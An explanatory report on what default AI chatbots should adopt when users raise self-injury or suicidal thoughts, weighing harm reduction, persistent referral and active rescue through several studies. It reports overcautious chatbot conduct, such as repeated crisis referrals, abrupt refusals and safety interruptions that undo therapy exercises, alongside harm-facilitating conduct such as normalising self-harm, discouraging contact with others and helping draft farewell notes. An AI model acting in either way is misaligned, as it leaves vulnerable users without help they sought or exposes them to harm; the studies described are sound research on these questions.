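# When affected groups disagree about what counts as harmful AI behavior

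## What a default is and why groups want different ones

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude receive the same question from many different people, and they have to answer before anything in the conversation shows who is asking. A chatbot's default is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. An affected group is a set of people who bear the consequences of a default, whether or not they use the chatbot. These groups can disagree about which default is harmful. For example, some people who live with self-harm want chatbots to discuss it frankly, while others, including bereaved families, want caution.

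Suppose a woman who self-injures writes to a general-purpose chatbot at night, asking how to look after a wound and how to get through until morning without telling anyone. She is an adult and her self-injury is non-suicidal, meaning that she hurts herself deliberately without intending to die, but her message mentions neither her age nor her intentions.

Under a frank default, the chatbot discusses a sensitive subject openly and in some practical detail. It would tell her how to keep the wound clean, what an infection looks like and which injuries need medical treatment tonight, and then suggest ways to let an urge pass. This is harm reduction, making a risky behavior less dangerous for people who are not ready or able to stop. Under a cautious default, the chatbot limits detail, adds warnings, or declines and points to outside help. It would express concern, say little or nothing about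 the wound, and refer her to a person or service outside the conversation, such as a crisis line. It would probably also urge her to tell someone, which she asked to avoid.

The frank answer is close to what some people in her position ask for. *Exploring Support Preferences for Young Women Who Self-Harm* (Rheinberger, Ravindra and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24. Many wanted to know how to care for an injury and when to get help with it, and had found this hard to learn except from others who self-harmed. They also wanted coping strategies that suited how they felt in the moment, and a way to read all this anonymously. But they preferred to get this information from health professionals, so the interviews are better evidence about what an answer should contain than about whether a chatbot should give it. The women also saw a danger that some information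 might encourage others to start self-harming. Three said they would not have wanted support at all.

### Who else has a stake

The wish not to tell anyone is common, though the words "without telling anyone" may alarm a reader. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About a fifth had injured themselves without suicidal intent in the past year. Asked why they turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% chose not wanting to burden or worry someone, 53% chose fear of judgment or misunderstanding, and 21.3% chose fear of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent had a husband with Alzheimer's and nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. Families can also encourage secrecy without meaning to. In *Am I really the priority here?*, a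 study of university students who self-harmed, students felt their partners' and relatives' distress as pressure to stop, which made them feel guilty and more likely to hide the self-harm.

Some people fear active rescue, in which someone sends police or emergency services to a person they judge to be at risk, with or without that person's consent. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that this fear leads some people with lived experience (first-hand experience of the condition or event at issue, as distinct from professional training in it) to avoid helplines. To them, a crisis line number is not the neutral, safe offer it may seem to others.

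A 14-year-old could type the same message. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists subjects on which ChatGPT should take extra care with users under 18. The message touches on two of them, self-harm and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior".

Bereaved parents have a stake in how a chatbot behaves, even if they took no part in the conversation. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A rule that protects only minors would not have covered her. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* concerns the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They say that a chatbot guided him to the decision, and they are campaigning for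 guardrails. The woman in the example does not want to die, but the parents' worry still bears on her case because self-injury and suicidality overlap. Saltz and Leibowicz treat the two as distinct, but they also count past self-injury among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk.

The clinician who may treat her next week is also affected. Nearly half of the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were in therapy at the time. Unlike a chatbot, a clinician has a legal duty of care, and has reason to worry both that the wound will become infected and that the patient has found a more comfortable way to keep it secret.

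### Why some default is unavoidable

The chatbot cannot tell from the text which of these people wrote it or whom the answer will affect. It receives a few lines of writing, and perhaps some earlier conversation, an account setting and instructions from the business deploying it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has the user's full situation or intent. Most AI systems also lack the person's history, which contains the best predictors of suicide. Even clinicians who have that history predict poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

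Refusing to answer is also a default, because the refusal goes to everyone who sent those words, just as an answer would. So is asking her age or her intentions first, and the chatbot usually cannot check the reply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Replies are then "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic adds that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe one.

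Companies write some of these policies down, as both documents show, and usually separate defaults from fixed limits, which no setting or instruction can remove. Defaults also come from training models on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare possible answers. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that this kind of training favors agreeable responses. Filters in the product also shape what users see. In Claude, for example, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) triggers a crisis banner when it detects suicide or self-harm. Finally, modes are settings that change the default, and either the user chooses them or the company assigns them. These sources may not match. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its written rules, so the woman may get an answer that nobody deliberately chose.

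### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue over the right answer to her message may be disagreeing about quite different things.

Groups may disagree about the facts of what an answer will cause. Advice on wound care might prevent infections and change nothing else, or it might make the next injury more likely. Professionals are split on this. *Walking a tightrope* (Gunnarsson and Moberg, 2025) reviewed the research on harm reduction for self-harm. In one survey of 90 clinicians, 84% recommended such strategies to people who self-harm. In another study, staff on psychiatric wards feared that the approach would make self-harm more severe and more frequent, though those who had tried it reported the opposite. Research could resolve this kind of dispute, but there is little of it. The review found seven eligible studies, all from the United Kingdom, and they mostly record how often people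 use the strategies and what they think of them.

Even if the research existed and everyone accepted it, a parent and a person who self-injures could still disagree about how bad each outcome is. Several of the university students thought self-harm served an important function in coping with difficult emotions, and one called it a good thing for her if nobody else had an opinion on it. Such a person may consider a night of shame after a refusal worse than another injury. A parent whose child has died may think that almost any increase in the risk of death outweighs any amount of comfort to other users. Neither better data nor a more capable model will change either person's mind. As OpenAI puts it, intelligence alone does not settle tradeoffs of ethics and values. Compromise or a vote can help, as can letting people choose for themselves when the consequences fall mainly on them.

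Who should carry the risk is a separate question, because a default can do well on average while its harms fall on the people least able to bear them. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits from chatbots, but the first group reported more drawbacks. The researchers asked about three kinds of "harm-facilitating" behavior: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, and reinforcing an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 90.5% of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients that year. These are recollections from a single survey, and they cannot show that chatbots made anyone worse. People may also disagree about whether calm advice on wound care "normalizes"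 self-injury.

Cautious defaults also disadvantage some people. In December 2025 OpenAI was starting to roll out a system that predicts users' ages and applies the under-18 experience whenever it is unsure. Adults placed in that experience can verify their age, but those who cannot or will not do so get answers meant for teenagers. When groups disagree about who should bear the burden of a default, the remedy is to shift that burden, for example by adding safeguards for those at most risk or using different defaults in different settings.

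Last, people disagree about standing, or whose view counts. Lived experience does not settle this, because both the woman who has self-injured and the parent who lost a child have it. The choice of whom to ask can also change the resulting rule. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked how a chatbot should respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, participants who had not had such thoughts in the past year favored crisis resources and handoff to a human more strongly than those who had. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that no single stakeholder can make such decisions. Its account of the March 2026 workshop names AI companies, mental health institutions and people with lived experience of self-harm and suicidal thoughts, but does not mention bereaved families. Deciding who has standing requires a procedure that people on both sides could accept before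 they know the outcome.

A company can easily apply the wrong remedy. For example, it might answer a bereaved parent with figures on user satisfaction, when the parent may be objecting that the company asked only users.

### A threshold for frankness

A small calculation shows how the disagreements fit together. Let p be the chance that a frank answer harms this asker, F the size of that harm, and C the harm that withholding the answer does to each of the other askers. If the chatbot is frank with everyone, the expected harm per message is p × F. If it is cautious with everyone, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Frankness therefore does less expected harm when

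p/(1 − p) < C/F.

For example, if F is 100 and C is 2, harming one vulnerable person is fifty times as bad as failing one of the others. C/F is then 0.02, and frankness is the better policy only if p is below about 2%. If C is 10 instead, the threshold rises to about 9%.

Suppose everyone agrees that p is 5%, and 1,000 people send the message. Frankness harms 50 of them, for a total of 5,000 units. Caution fails the other 950, for a total of 1,900 units if C is 2 and 9,500 if C is 10. The two sides accept the same facts but reach opposite conclusions, only because they differ on how bad it is to be turned away.

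Factual disagreement is mainly about p, the share of askers whom a frank answer would leave worse off than a cautious one. This can differ a good deal from the share who are in danger, for instance if the information is easy to find elsewhere. Disagreement about values concerns F and C. The parent's grief counts toward F, and any harm the cautious reply would have done to the same vulnerable person is subtracted from F. That harm may be large. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be a harm.

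The formula has no variable for distribution because it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Someone who thinks harm to the most vulnerable should count twice as much can double F, which lowers the threshold from 9% to about 5%. Standing is also not a variable in the formula, but it determines whose estimates of p, F and C are used.

Anthropic reasons similarly about extreme cases. It wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. A threshold of one in 1,000 implies that F is roughly a thousand times C. Those cases involve harm to other people, however. Anthropic also lists consent among the factors that should affect how much a harm weighs, and gives the example of a user who wants information that could harm only themselves.

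The formula leaves out consent, so an adult who understands and accepts a risk counts the same as a child who does not. It also leaves out rights. If the woman is entitled to accurate information about caring for her own body, she is still entitled to it when p rises above 2%. Trust is missing too, because the formula treats each message as a single event, while people learn from the answers they get. Many of the young women whom Rheinberger and colleagues interviewed had delayed telling their psychologists about self-harm because they feared their parents would find out. Similarly, a user who meets a refusal may leave out the self-injury next time and ask only about a wound, which would give the chatbot even less information.

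## When someone discloses suicidal thoughts: keep talking or refer onward

The woman who asked about her wound did not want to die. Suppose a week later she writes that she wishes she could fall asleep and never wake up. Few people would want a chatbot to ignore this or never mention outside help. People disagree about what it should do next, especially if she answers that she would rather not talk to anyone else.

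One position is that the chatbot should refer the user to outside help and keep repeating the referral. Suicide prevention programs already train laypeople to do something similar. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, point to one such program, Question, Persuade, Refer. Its trainees learn to ask someone directly whether they are thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help if they first refuse, and connect them with it.

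There are also reasons to want chatbots in particular to refer people onward. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested chatbots in conversations modeled on those of teenagers and found that the chatbots' safety behavior weakened as conversations grew longer. It concluded that chatbots should aim for "rapid handoff to appropriate human care" and not draw the conversation out. A handoff also brings in someone who can act. In the case Chatterjee reported, the mother knew that her daughter was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed, but the daughter had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts.

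Others, including many users, want the chatbot to stay in the conversation, because the person has already found something they are willing to talk to and repeated referrals may end the only conversation they will have that night. Some clinicians share part of this view. One clinician interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) said that therapists never take it for granted that someone has come to them, because some part of that person is looking for help. The paper treats turning to a chatbot in a crisis as a similar step toward help, which a dismissive reply can waste.

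People who fear active rescue object instead to being sent to a service that could trace them and dispatch the police. They may not mind being urged to call a sister or a friend, even several times. A chatbot that stays in the conversation but keeps mentioning a crisis line would satisfy many of the other users but still alarm this group.

### What chatbots do when the user declines

Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond after a user refuses a referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements adapted from a standard scale of suicide severity. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. Whenever a reply contained a referral, the simulated user turned it down, up to ten times, with lines such as "No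 thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The researchers defined a referral broadly, as any recommendation to contact another person or service or to be near someone. By that definition, every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Almost all of these first referrals named a specific resource.

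After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely from one another. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Mean persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, out of a possible 10. With eight of the chatbots, a single refusal was enough to end the referrals at least half the time, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

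Persistence is only part of the picture, as these figures from Nepal and colleagues show for seven of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies to refusals) | Offered to keep talking (% of replies to refusals) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
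| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Companies have in effect chosen opposite defaults. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeats the referral and does little else, while Claude Opus 5.5 immediately drops the referral, offers to keep talking and asks about the user's safety in every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol often refers the user and keeps talking, so a chatbot can do both.

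Developers may not have chosen these defaults deliberately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept referring through all ten refusals in only 4% of its conversations, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 99.3%, which does not look like one company-wide policy. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, such as the crisis banner that Claude's classifier triggers.

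The persistence score has a quirk too, because the refusal phase ended at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that skipped one reply counted as having stopped, even if it returned to the subject later. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score near the bottom, but after the user had changed the subject, Claude Opus 5.5 raised outside help again in 76% of its conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%. A parent who wants a chatbot to keep suggesting outside help would probably care about that difference.

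Nepal and colleagues could compare an older and a newer version in five model lines, and the newer version persisted less in all five. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. It fell only slightly in Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum, and in the two Claude lines, which were already close to zero. The data cannot show why.

The severity of the user's disclosure made surprisingly little difference to refusals. Chatbots sustained 3.01 refusals on average after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a stated intention to act. Which chatbot the person used mattered much more. Severity had a stronger effect after the change of subject, when 40.0% of conversations that opened with passive thoughts contained a new referral, compared with 68.4% of those that opened with intent.

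The chatbots did worst at persuasion, by the standards of gatekeeper training. Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help included a question about what stood in the way. The chatbots that persisted mostly repeated the recommendation. Those that stopped early were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, and the correlation between persistence and taking this role was strong across the 17 chatbots (−0.80). Gatekeepers learn to avoid that role because their job is to connect the person to help.

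Nepal and colleagues write that it "remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be". They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they also think repetition alone is not enough. Because the user was a script that declined in the same words every time, the experiment could not show whether any of these replies would have led a real person to call someone.

### Why other research found referrals missing

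*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) describes research showing that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. That seems to contradict a study in which every conversation contained a referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reported the same finding that month and is probably the research Nix described. If so, most of the contradiction arises because the two teams counted different things.

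Rein and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, asked licensed clinicians and crisis counselors to write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, an AI model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and a clinician edited and expanded it. Three AI judges then graded the replies of 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one checklist item about resources, such as a service or safety step the clinician had specified.

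Responses that miss an item usually still include a referral. Of the 200 such failures Rein and colleagues looked at, 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The 5.5% that offered none work out to about 2% of the recognized crises. Under Nepal and colleagues' broad definition, nearly all the others would have counted as referrals.

Two other design differences have the same effect. Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply, and in 21% of the longer conversations among those 200 failures, the model had offered a route to help earlier and then dropped it. Users in their study also sometimes hinted at distress, whereas the scripted users in the other study stated it outright. A model has to recognize a crisis before it can refer anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model on the benchmark, met only 20.2% of the criteria for doing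 so.

There is still disagreement about what makes a referral good enough. A generic crisis number satisfies one test but may fail the other. Rein and colleagues found signs that the models apply a different standard from the clinicians. They showed 22 of the models one of their own replies that had failed an item, next to a reply that satisfied it, and asked which was the better message to send. Most of the lost score came from items where the model did not choose the satisfactory reply as the better message, but could identify it once given the criterion. On resource items, 39.4% of the models' explanations included an explicit defense of the omission. The models also tended to favor longer replies, so their choices don't reflect clinical judgment alone. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians or the models were right.

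Earlier results were worse. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about a quarter of conversations. That study used older models and different scenarios, so the improvement is hard to measure. Models still handle indirect disclosures poorly. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

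### When a safety check interrupts the help

A referral can also come at a bad moment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four models play the therapist in prolonged exposure. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient deliberately relives a memory and learns that the distress is survivable. Comforting the patient or changing the focus at the wrong time can undo the exercise. Across 250 scenarios, AI judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought crisis lines or emergency services into the exercise. In one case, a patient was recalling a past assault, and the model told her to contact emergency services as if it were happening now. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of the 274 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two.

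BN and colleagues blame safety training, which they think rewards models for soothing people and pointing them to resources. That is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of safety training, because it compared four finished models and never the same model with and without the training. The judges, all AI models, also disagreed widely about what was therapeutically appropriate. One gave an average score of 0.52 and another 0.90.

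The steepest declines are based on only six scenarios classed as "imminent risk". At least one of these described a patient remembering a hostage-taking, so the AI model that sorted the scenarios may have made the same mistake as the models under test. The paper also gives two different appropriateness scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that level, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the dispute, BN and colleagues took 29 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a client learns to challenge an unhelpful thought, and added a mention of suicidal or self-harming thoughts or similar distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally acknowledged the addition, did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. At least one judge flagged such safety content in 31% of Claude's replies, up from 0.7% in the original exercises. Qwen 3.5 and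 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded as before, and BN and colleagues call both models robust.

A gatekeeper would give the same replies nearly opposite scores. Gatekeepers are trained to ask about thoughts of self-harm even when a client mentions them only in passing, so to them, carrying on with the exercise looks like a missed disclosure. BN and colleagues had told the models to leave out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. That makes sense if a clinician is supervising, but a general-purpose chatbot usually has no assurance that one is. Their results therefore support letting a therapy service change the default more than they support changing it for everyone.

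Nepal and colleagues mention this argument when they discuss why newer chatbots might persist less. They do not claim that it explains the decline.

### How users experience referrals and refusals

The simulations don't capture how users experience these conversations. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts (six clinicians and ten advocates). About a third of the users said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, a third feared judgment, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone.

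Most users were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% afterward did something the researchers considered helpful. They used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%), or talked to a peer (18%). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One user, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep. Another described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that got them through to the morning, when they could call their therapist.

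*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on refusals. Coincidentally, its authors also surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, but these were a mix of users and mental health professionals. They define refusal as any failure to engage in the way the user had reason to expect, which includes a polite change of topic as well as "I can't help with that".

Users described refusals as a sudden withdrawal of support. One felt he was losing a friend. Another felt ashamed the first time, and later preferred blunt refusals because gentle ones were harder to recognize and made her distrust the rest of the conversation. A man who was told to see a doctor found the advice infantilizing because he already knew doctors existed.

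These accounts support the proposal, made by both Tang and colleagues and Saltz and Leibowicz, that an abrupt refusal is itself a harm. A professional in the interviews explained that someone who already feels hopeless may conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Filters can have the same effect when they leave a reply empty. Rein and colleagues found that one model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was about a third in conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but under 1% in those about planning a suicide. A test that counts only harmful content would pass all of these empty replies.

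But a refusal that hurts may still do some good. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened earlier. When Tang and colleagues asked people to rate refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. Professionals rated refusals somewhat more favorably than users did (4.07 against 3.64). This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because there were so few participants and opinions varied widely within each group.

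The proposal also applies more to referrals that replace the conversation, which are refusals in Tang and colleagues' sense, than to referrals that come with an offer to keep talking, which are not necessarily refusals. All but three of the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' test made that offer in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals.

Varadarajan and colleagues began with posts people had written without prompting from researchers. They collected more than 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress or suicide risk, and closely analyzed 100 of those before designing their survey. They set the software's cutoffs loosely, requiring at least half of the borderline posts to be on topic, so not all 2,008 posts are by people with suicidal thoughts. In the survey, participants ranked honesty above warmth.

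The survey also found weaker support for crisis resources and handoffs among people who had recently had suicidal thoughts. These people may know better than others what escalation is like and the harm it can do. Or their reluctance may be part of the condition. Nepal and colleagues cite research on "help negation", the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be the least willing to seek help. Someone could therefore accept every answer in the survey and still argue that it shows why chatbots need to keep referring people. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true of the same person.

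None of these samples can show how common a reaction is. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and accepted only people who had already used AI in a crisis, so their sample leaves out people who called a helpline instead and anyone who died. Only four of the 53 participants said they had been actively suicidal at the time. Even if a random sample of 53 included no helpline callers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Tang and colleagues drew their scenarios from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are more likely to surface, and only 13 of their 32 users had met a refusal when seeking support. These studies show that some people experience referrals as dismissal, and why, but not whether a more persistent default would prevent deaths or lead to more of them.

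### The dispute over active rescue

People who fear active rescue are often right about what can happen. Tang and colleagues note that when US crisis lines detect imminent risk, they may intervene without the caller's consent, which can include locating the caller and sending the police. Media reports have described harm after families asked for mental health help and police responded. The risk is especially high for communities that already face more surveillance and police violence.

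One user told Tang and colleagues that calling 988, the US crisis line, when someone does not need it can bring the police to the door for a welfare check. She said the line had once checked her location, which felt like an invasion of privacy and made it of very limited use to her. A chatbot's referral therefore carried a risk for her, whereas the man who came to appreciate the same message lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center.

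The risks can be greater outside the United States. Ajmani and colleagues point out that suicide-related acts can have legal consequences, including criminal ones, in many jurisdictions. Even in the United States, a leaked record of a crisis can affect someone's job or benefits. A chatbot may not know which country the user is in, let alone how the local police behave.

The case for active rescue is that death is irreversible, and a person who says they will die today may be in a state that will pass. Most people survive an unwanted visit from the police and may later forgive it. Clinicians work under a version of active rescue. A professional in Tang and colleagues' study tells all her patients at the outset that she has to take steps to keep them safe if they make her very concerned that they will kill themselves. Her patients may not like this rule, but they know it before they decide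 what to say.

Opponents of involuntary intervention can answer that such a rule also harms people, because those who fear it don't disclose their suicidal thoughts. Whether the rule prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how often a rescue prevents a death, how often a rescue injures or traumatizes someone, and how many people keep quiet because of the rule. The studies of chatbot users measure none of these. Even people who agreed on all three numbers could still disagree about whether anyone may override a competent adult's refusal.

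A chatbot's default response can avoid part of this dispute. Before giving a crisis number, it could briefly warn, as the professional does with her patients, that the service may send help without consent if staff believe a life is in immediate danger. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study also wanted several options suited to the person's circumstances rather than a single standard message. Both changes would let the woman who fears a welfare check choose a friend or a doctor instead. But the warning might deter someone who would otherwise have called and been glad they did.

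Neither change helps when a user says they will act today and rejects every option. In that case, people who accept active rescue and people who reject it want different things from a chatbot, and better wording will not resolve that disagreement.

### Does asking raise risk, and do people follow referrals?

Some of the disagreement is factual. One old worry is that asking about suicide plants the idea. If it did, gatekeeper training would be dangerous, and so would most current chatbots, because 72.6% of first replies in Nepal and colleagues' test asked about the user's safety.

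Research with human questioners gives little support to the worry that asking about suicide plants the idea. Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled the results of 13 studies and found no significant harmful effect either. So this worry is a poor reason for a chatbot to avoid the question. But these reviews cover people asking in research and clinical settings, not a chatbot asking in nearly every reply, as the Claude models did after a refusal.

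The evidence on referrals is less encouraging. Nepal and colleagues summarize research showing that only a minority of people call when a crisis line appears in their online searches about suicide, and that many who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis do not attend follow-up appointments. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it but not, on average, their behavior. But Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who use them. A referral may be worth making even if most people ignore it, especially since it adds only one sentence to the chatbot's reply.

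That argument is strongest for the first referral. By the fifth, the people most likely to act on it have probably done so, and those who remain have said no four times. A different kind of reply might still change their minds. Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user think of one person they could contact, work out what to say and deal with whatever is stopping them. For the woman in the example, this could mean asking who she would least mind telling and drafting a text to that person. This is close to what gatekeepers mean by persuasion, and it respects the wish to keep talking. But it starts with asking about barriers, which chatbots did in only 2% of the replies urging help.

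Nobody has shown that bridge conversations work better than repeating a crisis number. The 60% of users who took a helpful step had no comparison group, and some would have taken it anyway. Ajmani and colleagues also warn that the approach may not suit someone who needs emergency help now, that it may require the chatbot to collect and keep more sensitive information, and that people may come to rely on the chatbot instead of seeking help from other people. Adding to this last concern, Nepal and colleagues cite a finding that whether people intend to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts appears largely unrelated to whether they intend to seek it from other people.

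How many times an AI should repeat a referral depends on what one more referral does. Suppose it leads one user in 100 to contact someone and drives five in 100 to leave the conversation. It then does more good than harm only if each contact is worth more than five times as much as each lost conversation would have been. Losing a conversation does a lot of harm if it was moving the user toward other people, but may do little harm or even help if it was replacing contact with them.

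Researchers could estimate the two rates by experiment, and Nepal and colleagues call for experimental evidence of how chatbots' responses to refusals affect help-seeking. They also ask for input from the people affected. An experiment cannot replace that input, because it could count contacts and departures but not show how much each one matters.

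## When someone asks for information about self-injury: harm reduction or refusal

When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, people disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking or refer the user elsewhere. A request for information about self-injury raises a different problem, because the answer's content can help or injure. A good answer could help the woman who asked about her wound avoid an infection. If she asked how to injure herself with less risk, the facts that might protect her could help someone else do more damage. She could also return to the answer on a night when she does want to die.

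### What people ask for

Requests for statistics cause little conflict. Students, journalists and bereaved relatives all have reasons to ask how many people die by suicide each year, and the figure doesn't help anyone hurt themselves.

There is also wide agreement that chatbots should suggest ways to ride out an urge, except for substitutes, which are meant to give a sensation similar to self-injury while doing little damage. In the survey that Gunnarsson and Moberg describe, the clinicians who recommended harm reduction were recommending substitutes, and very few had suggested ways to make self-injury itself safer. NSUN, a British network of people with lived experience of mental distress, denies in *Self-harm* that substitutes are harm reduction.

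Teaching wound care has broad support, though not from everyone who self-harms. Gunnarsson and Moberg describe interviews with eleven 14- and 15-year-olds in a British program for young people who self-harm. One participant thought teaching wound care pushed people toward self-harm and compared it to helping a killer get away with murder.

The sharpest disagreement is over advice on safer ways to self-injure, which accepts the injury and tries to limit the damage. NSUN defends harm reduction as a way to help people survive by the least harmful means possible in that moment. Many of the clinicians in Gunnarsson and Moberg's review thought such advice condones self-harm.

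Finally, some people ask about lethality, such as which method is most likely to kill. The purpose of harm reduction is to keep people alive, so it gives no reason to answer this for a person in distress. But a father who wants to make the house safe for a suicidal daughter may need some of the same information.

### Sullivan's case for allowing some self-injury

Clinicians and philosophers were arguing about safer self-injury long before chatbots. Sullivan (2017), in *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?*, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, defended it for some psychiatric inpatients. Patrick Sullivan had worked for decades in mental health nursing, and he later reprinted the paper in his doctoral thesis, *The balance between autonomy and paternalism in mental health care* (2019). His argument has five main premises:

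1. Self-injury helps some people cope with overwhelming distress, so preventing it can make the distress worse.
2. Prevention on a ward involves searches, constant observation and sometimes restraint, which harm the patient's privacy, liberty and autonomy.
3. Prevention often fails, and a desperate patient may injure herself secretly and more dangerously.
4. Many people who self-injure can make competent decisions about treatment, even if they struggle to control the behavior.
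5. Medicine already accepts some harm for the sake of a larger benefit, as in painful surgery.

Sullivan concludes that letting a patient injure herself more safely while she learns other ways to cope can reduce harm overall, and that staff are then sometimes obliged to allow it. His example is a fictional 35-year-old, Alison, whose clinical team gives her access to clean equipment and teaches her to avoid serious damage. In return, she agrees to psychological therapy aimed at reducing and eventually stopping the self-injury.

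He sets strict conditions. The patient must consent and must not be suicidal. He also admits that the case for harm reduction is much weaker without therapy. In a blog post, *Harm* (2017), he describes harm reduction as an adjunct to treatment and says he does not support its routine use.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, and the evidence for that premise is thin. Sullivan calls some of it anecdotal. He also takes the high rate of self-injury on psychiatric wards as a sign that prevention does not work, but wards admit many people because they self-injure, so the rate would be high even if prevention worked fairly well.

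### Pickard and Pearce's reply

In a response invited by the journal, *Balancing costs and benefits*, Pickard and Pearce (2017) accept much of Sullivan's argument. They agree that self-injury is a choice and that patients who are not acutely ill usually keep the capacity to make decisions about it, but they object that he considers too few of the drawbacks.

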